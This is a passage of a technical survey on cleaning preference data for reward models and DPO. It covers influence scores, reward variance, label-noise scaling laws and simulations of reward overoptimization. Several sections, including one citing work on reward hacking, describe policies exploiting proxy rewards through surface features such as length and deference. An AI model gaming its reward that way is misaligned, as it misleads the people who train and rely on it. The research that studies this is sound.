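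The hardest requirement to meet is a gold reward for the optimized policy's answers. A developer who had one could train on it directly and wouldn't need to clean the preference data. A substitute that is easier to obtain would be an ordinary influence score whose target set consists of human-labelled pairs of the trained policy's own answers. This score would use the right pairs but wouldn't weight them correctly. The target set would also need renewing after cleaning, because a cleaned reward model leads to a different policy with a different covariance.

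When the policy is not at the exact optimum, the calculation has to account for how training responds to the reward model. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) sets up such a problem, in which the outer level optimizes the reward model's parameters, the inner level trains the policy, and comparisons are sampled from the trained policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) combines influence functions with policy gradients for a different purpose. In its setting, developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers, and influence functions are used to calculate how those answers would change the reward model.

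The closest published result concerns which pairs to label in the first place. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, bound how far a DPO policy trained on $n$ comparisons falls short of the best possible one. Up to constants, the shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the optimal policy's answers. $\Sigma$ measures how well the labelled pairs cover each direction, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that ignores directions the data cannot identify. Data is therefore most valuable in directions that the optimal policy depends on and the existing pairs cover poorly. A matching lower bound implies that no other way of fitting a policy to the same pairs could do much better on average.

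The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some setting of the policy's parameters is exactly optimal, so it does not cover biased labels. Han and colleagues also tested the final policy in experiments. On five simulated problems, they compared their selection rule with one that picks pairs to improve ranking accuracy, and theirs reduced the shortfall by a further 4 to 44%. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic-HH. GPT-4.1 judged the policy trained on the half their rule selected to be better than one trained on an arbitrary half.

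### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model with no ranking errors can be poor for training a policy. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make an answer more probable when its reward is above the policy's average. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, no answer's reward is far above the average and the policy hardly changes. Accuracy doesn't detect this problem because it ignores the gaps between scores.

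A policy learns slowly when the reward variance is low, where reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a given prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least a constant times the average starting variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. It holds because a low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training.

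Two further theorems use this bound. The first shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and another that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but improves it quickly. The accurate model ranks the answers correctly but gives almost equal scores to all the probable ones, while the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest. The second theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to only one answer, with a different good answer in each case. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the first model, but it gets almost no signal from the second if it almost never writes the other answer.

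These proofs show only that bad cases exist, and Razin and colleagues state that accurate reward models are not inherently poor teachers. The last two theorems also assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. These results don't apply to best-of-$n$, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would raise their variance but also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this rescaling did not change the pattern of results, and they put all reward models on the same scale for their main tests.

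Those tests used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong public reward model as the gold reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many other models, with all labels supplied by the gold reward. A sixth was made by compressing the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing their order.

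| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained reward models, the most accurate on the fixed dataset was the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage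 disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off earlier under the proxies and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models. One of them, the compressed model, has perfect accuracy and very low variance by design, which helps explain the negative correlation with accuracy. In the other five, which were trained, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so those five alone can't show which of the two explains the differences in gold reward. The compressed model is the evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy.

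A second experiment paired four public reward models with several starting policies, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the score it assigned, but not in the gold reward, because high variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is right.

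Slow learning can also protect a policy from errors in the reward model. In the simplest form of policy gradient, an answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the three-answer example, A's logit at first rises about 19 times as fast as C's. The policy settles on A, the best answer, long before C's slightly higher proxy reward can have much effect. Best-of-64 with the same reward model, by contrast, returns C 73% of the time.

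*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the proxy and gold rewards disagree only on answers that are improbable at the start of training, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be. This is compatible with *Chasing the Tail*, where errors on the rare best-scoring answers cause nearly all the damage, because that result describes a policy that has reached the optimum. How much a cleaned dataset should focus on rare answers therefore depends on how far the developer intends to optimize.

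Shang and colleagues also describe how correcting an error can slow training. In their simulation, the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more probable at the start, a policy trained on the gold reward concentrates on it and then stalls. With a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. Cleaning that restored the true 0.8 would make the reward model more accurate, but the policy would take longer to reach the best answer. The proof covers a single prompt with exact gradients, so it is unclear how often this happens in real training.

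### What cleaner labels can still change

None of this makes cleaning pointless, but its likely benefit depends on the kind of error. Random flips pull the recorded preferences toward 50% without reversing them, so a reward model that fits the labels learns smaller margins with the right sign. With 20% of labels flipped, the margins shrink as follows:

| True preference | True margin | Recorded preference | Learned margin |
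|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

No margin can exceed 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference, so the largest gaps shrink the most. The table treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to fit many overlapping pairs with one score per answer, so it can only approximate these margins.

Smaller margins weaken the training signal. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer in the 90% pair by 81 with the clean margin and by about 8 with the noisy one. A developer could undo most of this difference by roughly halving $\beta$, without removing any comparisons. If a policy trained on cleaned data beats one trained on noisy data at the same $\beta$, the improvement may come only from stronger optimization. A fair test would tune $\beta$ for both, or compare the policies at the same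 distance from the reference model. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the answers, so with unlimited data random flips need not affect it.

With limited data, random flips also make the rewards harder to estimate. For evenly matched answers, a label with flip rate $\eta$ carries $(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much information about the true preference as a clean one. At a 20% flip rate, this factor is 0.36, so removing exactly the wrong labels would help much more than losing 20% of the data would hurt.

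Actual detectors are much less precise. The detector that Min and colleagues tested would flag about 5,500 of 15,000 comparisons to catch 80% of the planted length errors. If those errors had been random flips among evenly matched answers, the full dataset would carry as much information as 11,300 clean comparisons, and the pruned dataset as much as 8,700. For pairs on which 90% of people agree, the two datasets would be nearly equal, at 7,900 and 7,600. So deleting the flagged comparisons at that threshold would probably not help if the errors were random.

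Unlike random mistakes, systematic bias can reverse the sign of a margin. Suppose people judging on merit prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, a margin of 0.41, but the annotators' taste for length adds 0.8 to the long answer's reward. The learned margin is then −0.39, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. Lowering $\beta$ or drawing more answers in best-of-$n$ makes this worse. Removing the comparisons responsible could restore the right order, which no change to $\beta$ can do. The theoretical case for cleaning is therefore much stronger for systematic bias than for random mistakes, provided the target set doesn't have the same bias.

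Deletion also cannot add comparisons that nobody collected. A dataset of 15,000 pairs sampled from the three-answer model would contain about 570 pairs of A and C. If annotators mislabelled many of them, finding those labels could prevent the collapse at 64 draws. If the dataset had no such pairs, C's score would depend on how the reward model generalizes from other answers, and the developer would need new labels on the answers the optimized policy writes.

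## Simulations with a known true reward: accuracy, label noise and overoptimization

Theory shows that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy, but not how often this happens or how much better labels improve a policy. Simulations can measure both because the experimenter knows the true reward. A proxy reward model learns from a gold model's labels, and the gold model then scores the answers produced by optimizing against the proxy. Experimenters can reverse some labels before training the proxy to measure how much the errors harm the policy. None of the simulations below uses influence scores, so they indicate how much perfect cleaning could help, and an actual detector would achieve less.

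### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the gold reward as optimization proceeds. They measure how far the policy has moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and count the gold reward from zero at the start:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

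Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the curve bends down later. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\gamma$. Lowering $\gamma$ by 10% therefore raises the peak reward by 11%, and raising $\alpha$ by 10% raises it by 21%. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

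The two coefficients correspond roughly to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both rewards average zero. Among answers with a given proxy reward, the average gold reward is the proxy reward times a constant below one. As the proxy reward rises, the gold reward therefore rises more slowly but never falls. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy extrapolates badly. Cleaning that only reduces noise should make the initial rise steeper. Cleaning would delay the decline only if it changed how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers.

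Their results on dataset size show that deleting comparisons can hurt performance. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that point more data always helped. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Repeating the comparisons left after cleaning, as Driss and colleagues did to keep the number of training steps constant, therefore does not replace the information in the deleted ones.

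Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss produce similar gold rewards at best-of-1,000, regardless of model or dataset size. This supports using influence scores, which estimate such a loss. However, every label in that experiment agreed with the gold model, and the validation pairs were answers from the policy itself, neither of which is usually true of a developer's target set.

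In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a KL penalty acted like early stopping. If so, policies trained on the data before and after cleaning could be compared at the same distance, even if they were trained with different penalties. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings.

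### How the peak grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. Their gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. They trained proxies for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, always including all 300 for each prompt they used. For testing, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried values of $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded how much the highest average gold reward exceeded that of a single draw.

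For ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, this peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons (R-squared 0.992). A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990), while curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse (0.803 and 0.571). Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. If $a$ is zero, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only 11%.

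The same square root appears in a simple selection problem. Suppose every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so on average they cover at most $2pM$ relevant ones. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, which limits what the data can contribute. Staying within $K$ nats of the reference model separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues combine the two limits:

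$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This bound applies however the developer uses the comparisons. A dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their full ranking, comes within a constant factor of it. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow in line with $\log M$, because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one invites overoptimization. The curve fitted the paper's experiments even though the gold rewards were not exactly normal. On the four prompts examined, their distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

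The law also fitted larger proxies, with an R-squared of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues then tested a second optimizer, exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers to approximate the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. The fits were nearly identical. Neither method updates a language model's weights, so the experiments don't show whether PPO follows the same law.

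### What removing random errors could gain

The law gives a way to estimate what random labelling errors cost. At a 20% flip rate, comparisons between evenly matched answers keep 36% of their information, so 100,000 noisy comparisons carry about as much as 36,000 clean ones. Correcting every label would restore the difference:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log 100{,}000}}{\sqrt{\log 36{,}000}} = \frac{3.393}{3.239} \approx 1.05$$

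Perfect correction would therefore raise the peak gain by about 5%. This figure assumes that $a$ is zero, as in the theory. Aouad and colleagues do not report the fitted values, but there is a limit to how far $a$ can lower the curve, because a single draw has a gain of zero and the peak cannot be below that. The proportional rise is largest if 600 comparisons produced no gain at all. The table gives both cases for 100,000 comparisons:

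| Labels flipped | Equivalent clean comparisons | Rise in peak gain if $a = 0$ | Rise if 600 comparisons gave no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 36,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 30% | 16,000 | 9% | 48% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 18% | 146% |

The proxy with 600 comparisons probably learned very little, because Aouad and colleagues update the proxy once per 600 comparisons, so it received only one update. That favours the last column. Part of the growth with $M$ may also come from these extra updates, and label noise does not reduce their number. 100,000 noisy comparisons still provide about 167 updates, while 36,000 clean ones provide 60. Larger datasets in this experiment also covered more prompts, and noise does not reduce that coverage either. Treating noise as lost data therefore probably overstates the harm it does, and the gain from correcting a 20% flip rate is likely to be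 well below 22%.

Label noise removes more information when the two answers are not evenly matched, which is often the case. For pairs on which 90% of people agree, flipping 20% of labels at random leaves about 17% of the information, and the estimate with $a = 0$ rises to roughly 9%.

Deleting wrong labels raises the peak less than correcting them. Deleting exactly the 20,000 wrong labels would leave 80,000 clean comparisons and raise the peak by about 4%. Deleting what a realistic detector flags could lower the peak. Min and colleagues planted length errors, and their detector catches 80% of them at one threshold. If those errors had been random flips, deleting everything flagged at that threshold would lower the peak by about 1%, by the same formula.

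Label noise also reduces how far a policy can be optimized against a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. In the theory, the best KL budget is close to $\log(pM)$, so reducing the effective data to 36% lowers it by about one nat. For best-of-$n$, this divides the best $n$ by about 2.8. A developer who chose $n$ as if the labels were clean would optimize too far and get a lower true reward than the same noisy proxy gives at its best $n$.

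Aouad and colleagues tested label noise by drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the better answer as preferred. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root law still fitted the two smaller proxies, with an R-squared between 0.947 and 0.963. These errors fall mostly on near-ties, so they should do less harm than random flips.

Their theory agrees with the estimate for very large datasets. They prove that the loss from Bradley-Terry noise vanishes as the dataset grows, and the gain from correcting random flips, roughly $\log(1/0.36)/(2\log M)$ when $a = 0$, also shrinks toward zero. But the proof is of little use at 100,000 comparisons, because when the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold rewards, the bound on the loss drops below one standard deviation only at about $10^{70}$ comparisons.

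A uniform flip rate is also a simplification. Complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Suppose labels are never flipped on the easy half of the prompts and are flipped 40% of the time on the difficult half. The overall rate is still 20%, but comparisons on the difficult prompts keep only 4% of their information. Cleaning would help a great deal on difficult prompts and not at all on easy ones, and an average over all prompts would not show this difference.

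### Why bias falls outside the estimate

The estimate covers only errors that average out with enough data. In these simulations the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results, so if it scores long answers higher, longer answers are better by definition. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. Their design captures the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

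A simulation could include this gap by using one gold model for labelling and another for judging. A simple version has an exact answer. Suppose the labels reflect true quality plus a bias, such as a taste for length, and the two are independent and normally distributed across answers with standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_b$. With unlimited data the proxy learns their sum perfectly. Best-of-$n$ sampling then achieves the following share of the gain that unbiased labels would give, whatever the value of $n$:

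$$\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

A bias that varies half as much as quality reduces the gain by 11%, and one that varies as much as quality reduces it by 29%. Removing the bias would raise the gain by 12% in the first case and 41% in the second. A larger dataset reduces the loss from random errors but not the loss from bias.

Even this is a mild case, because an independent bias slows the rise of the gold reward but never makes it fall. A bias can do more damage under strong optimization. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that optimization favours surface features such as length and deference because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A cleaning method that found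 only random errors would not fix this problem.

### Injected noise and a DPO policy

Best-of-$n$ and tilting only select among existing answers. An older paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measures how label errors affect a policy whose weights change. Gao, Alon and Metzler used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, on summarization and dialogue. They varied the error rate from 5 to 50%, trained the smaller model with DPO, and counted how often the gold model preferred its answers to those it gave before preference tuning. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

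When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With entirely random labels, the tuned model lost to the original. The scaling-law estimate also shows little gain from cleaning at a 10% flip rate and much more at 40%, because the information in each label falls toward zero as the rate approaches one half.

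Label errors did similar harm at the same rate whether they came from random flips, sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, or a copy of the gold reward with added noise. This is somewhat surprising, since errors on near-ties should matter less. It suggests that the error rate alone is a reasonable guide to the harm, at least for errors that, like these, do not systematically favour one type of answer.

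A stronger KL penalty did not help against label noise, and on summarization it sometimes made the policy worse. We would expect this if random flips shrink the learned margins, since a stronger penalty weakens the signal further.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried removing comparisons in which the gold model had low confidence. They computed its confidence by applying the logistic function to the gap between the two gold rewards, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data and still improved the policy consistently, both with Bradley-Terry errors and with errors from the noisy copy. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that the policy got worse under every kind of noise.

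Filtering did not help when labels were flipped at random. The error rate among the remaining comparisons was the same at every threshold, so the filter must have used only the size of the gap, not whether the recorded label agreed with it. An influence score does depend on the recorded label, because reversing the label changes the sign of the comparison's gradient, so the failure on random flips doesn't apply to influence-based cleaning. The success on the other two kinds of error may not hold for influence-based cleaning either, because the filter had access to the gold model that later scored the policy.

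A newer experiment gives similar results for the reward model alone. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy was close to chance only when all the labels were random. Removing random errors can therefore bring only limited improvement, though the paper did not train any policies.

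### Does accuracy predict the policy?

Studies of influence-based cleaning mostly report accuracy, so it would help to know how much a given rise in accuracy improves the policy. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suits this question well. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each one. The models therefore differ in the same way as reward models trained before and after random errors are removed. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy by the gold reward gained by optimizing the gold model itself.

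The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Both are fairly high, but the 90 pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same ten reward models. The PPO result is also unstable. When Wen and colleagues reran PPO with the same reward models and no KL penalty, the correlation was 0.48. In a separate best-of-$n$ experiment, accuracy was much less predictive when the reward models differed in training data than when they differed in size. That is discouraging for data cleaning, which changes the training data but not the model's size.

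If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine the policy's gain exactly. Wen and colleagues calculate a version of this relation numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. With accuracy $A$ on random pairs of answers, best-of-$n$ sampling achieves a share $\sin\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big)$ of the gain that a perfect reward model would give:

| Accuracy | Share of the perfect gain |
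|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Under favourable assumptions, even a small rise in accuracy is worthwhile. Raising it from 70% to 71.5% would increase the policy's gain by about 6%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias measured an improvement in accuracy of about 1.5 points after deletion.

The reward models that Wen and colleagues trained did not all follow this noise-only relation. Heavy optimization hardly lowered the gold reward when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it lowered the reward noticeably with nearly every proxy when the gold model had been trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Some proxy-gold pairs in the two cases had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have predicted which policies would lose gold reward.

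How well accuracy predicts the policy's quality also depends on the test pairs. For best-of-$n$, the most informative pairs combined an answer from the middle of the gold ranking with a lower-ranked one, while for PPO they combined a high-ranked answer with a middle-ranked one. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively and produces more high-ranked answers. This fits the theoretical result in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the best answers harm the policy most, and it suggests building a target set for PPO from pairs of good and very good answers.

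Other changes to the test set made less difference. Sampling the test answers from the model that would later be optimized lowered the correlation for best-of-$n$ from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by about 0.04 for both methods, with the best ranking measure tested. The type of prompt mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-$n$ results on mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results, possibly because prompts of different types affect one another during PPO training.

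Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train T5 models to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They report that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks. If this result held generally, it would undermine the case for cleaning preference data.

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about labels. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by using reward models from different points in training, from 2 to 5,730 steps, without changing the labels. The judges were also barely more accurate than the best reward models tested. For example, the relevance judge was 69.6% accurate, and the most accurate relevance reward model reached 69%. Chance could explain part of the pattern too, because if twenty reward models were equally good for training policies,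 the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in twenty.

The models were also small, with at most 770 million parameters in the policy, and Chen and colleagues call for tests on larger ones. They observed that the best reward model for relevance gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that reward variance matters alongside accuracy, and variance is a more plausible explanation for that model's advantage than a benefit from inaccuracy itself.

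Later work on more capable models supports the difference between best-of-$n$ and PPO. *RewardBench 2* used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark results of the answers they chose. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because answers on most of these benchmarks can be checked without a gold reward model.

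For PPO, the paper tested 17 reward models and found that accuracy stopped mattering beyond a fairly low level. Poor reward models produced poor policies. But reward models that came from the same model family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts produced about equally good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. These policies averaged around 60 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 before training. Influence-based cleaning improves accuracy by far less than the 19 points separating those reward models, so a developer using PPO could clean the data, measurably improve the reward model and see no change in the policy.

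*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, found even weaker relationships. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, while the two other benchmarks compared had correlations below 0.15. Because its correlation was higher for PPO, best-of-$n$'s advantage in predictability may depend on the task.

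Shang and colleagues tried to improve on plain accuracy by weighting each wrong ranking by the harm it should do during policy-gradient training. Their analysis implies that many errors are harmless. For example, if the proxy scores an answer below the policy's starting average, training will usually not make it more likely, so the exact score hardly matters unless the answer is really the best one available. On Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted measures typically predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so to find out whether cleaning the data has improved the policy, a developer still has to train it and compare.

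## Influence functions applied directly to DPO

An influence score for the DPO loss estimates how a comparison changes the policy's own parameters, without using a reward model. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to select training data for five language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Language-model judges rated the answers from all five as better than those from the same models trained on the full dataset. It is less clear that the answers improved because the selected data lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, which is what the score predicts, since a DPO policy's answers can get worse while that loss is still falling.

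### The score for the DPO loss

For a comparison $z$, let $m(z)$ be the implicit reward margin under the current policy. Let $\delta(z)$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer:

$$\delta(z) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

The reference model's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the margin is simply $\beta\,\delta(z)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

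$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(z) = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m(z))\big)\,\delta(z)$$

Putting this into the influence formula, once for the training comparison and once for each target comparison $t$, gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m(z))\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[(1-\sigma(m(t)))\,\delta(t)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\delta(z)$$

The score is negative (helpful) if $z$ pushes the policy in the direction the target comparisons favour, and positive (harmful) if it pushes the other way. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the comparisons they call "large-IF" are the most helpful ones.

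The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks as the policy learns a comparison. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, it is 0.5 for every comparison. Later it falls to about 0.05 for a comparison with a margin of 3 and rises to about 0.95 for one with a margin of −3. Comparisons that the policy has already learned therefore score close to zero, while those it still contradicts can have large scores of either sign. The score also depends on gradient size. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can have large gradients and end up at either extreme of the ranking.

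Zhang and colleagues use the identity matrix as the Hessian. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that, on a reward model, this shortcut identified helpful comparisons well but not harmful ones. If the same is true for DPO, the scores would be more useful for choosing which comparisons to keep than which to delete.

Even without a reward model, the influence score does not measure the quality of the policy's answers, because it uses a fixed set of answers, which in many preference datasets come from other models. A score that did measure this would have to use pairs of the policy's own answers, as with reward models. The two scores can differ widely once the policy has moved away from the fixed set.

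### The most helpful-looking data overfits

Zhang and colleagues first tested the scores on small models. They took 5,000 training, 3,000 target and 300 test comparisons from UltraFeedback. They then trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on the training comparisons with DPO for five epochs (full passes through the data). After each epoch, they scored the training comparisons, split them into thirds and continued training from that checkpoint on one third at a time.

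| Data used to continue training | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Third with the most harmful scores | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle third | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Third with the most helpful scores | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The first row matches the theory, but the last is surprising because a larger margin means a lower loss for any single comparison. The average margin and average loss can still rise together because the loss penalizes wrong rankings much more than it rewards very large margins. Suppose two test comparisons each have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If further training changes their margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss more than triples to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the data that looks most helpful leads to this kind of overfitting, greatly enlarging a few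 margins at the expense of many others.

They therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps only comparisons whose scores lie between two cutoffs and discards those that look most helpful as well as those that look most harmful. Overlapping splits, with 60% of the data in each group, gave similar results.

Their theoretical argument for keeping comparisons with mid-range scores is weaker than their experiment. They show that errors in the target set reduce the correlation between measured and true influence, which makes selection from either end less reliable. But if the errors are independent of the true scores and normally distributed, comparisons with better measured scores still have better true scores on average. The argument therefore justifies trusting extreme scores less, but not preferring mid-range ones.

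The test loss also fell at first when training continued on the most helpful third. An influence score is a first-order estimate, so it may have been accurate for small updates but not for the large change that followed. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate might have kept the benefit of this data without discarding any of it.

### A cheaper filter

Computing the scores for the 5,000 training comparisons took about 10 hours for Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 GPU, even without a Hessian. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that need no gradients. The first, LossDiff, compares the current policy with an auxiliary model trained on the target set:

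$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(\theta;z) - \ell(\theta_{\mathrm{target}};z)$$

If the auxiliary model is one small gradient step of size $\eta$ from the current policy, LossDiff equals $-\eta\,\mathcal{I}(z)$ to first order, where $\mathcal{I}(z)$ is computed with the identity matrix as the Hessian. A comparison is helpful if training on the target set makes its label easier to predict. The actual auxiliary model is trained for a full stage, which takes hundreds of steps on the main dataset, so the equality is only a rough guide. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, LossDiff and the influence scores had a correlation of 0.77, with both signed so that higher means more helpful.

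The second quantity is the implicit reward margin, which requires no target set. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses it to measure how difficult a comparison is. A strongly negative margin means that the policy still assigns a much higher implicit reward to the rejected response after training on all the data. For Llama-3.2-1B, the margin's correlation with influence was 0.67 early in training but 0.06 after five epochs. By then the policy had probably fitted most of the training labels, right or wrong, so the margin no longer distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones.

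The combined filter, LossDiff-IRM, keeps comparisons that fall in the middle range of both quantities. Scoring the 5,000 comparisons took about five minutes, not counting training the auxiliary model. The filter's selections overlapped by 77% with those of truncated influence for Llama-3.2-1B after one epoch. This overlap is only limited evidence that the two methods agree, because two nearly unrelated rules can select much of the same data if both keep a large middle section. Selections by the margin alone still overlapped with those of truncated influence by 55% when the margin's correlation with influence had fallen to 0.06.

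### Win rates after selection

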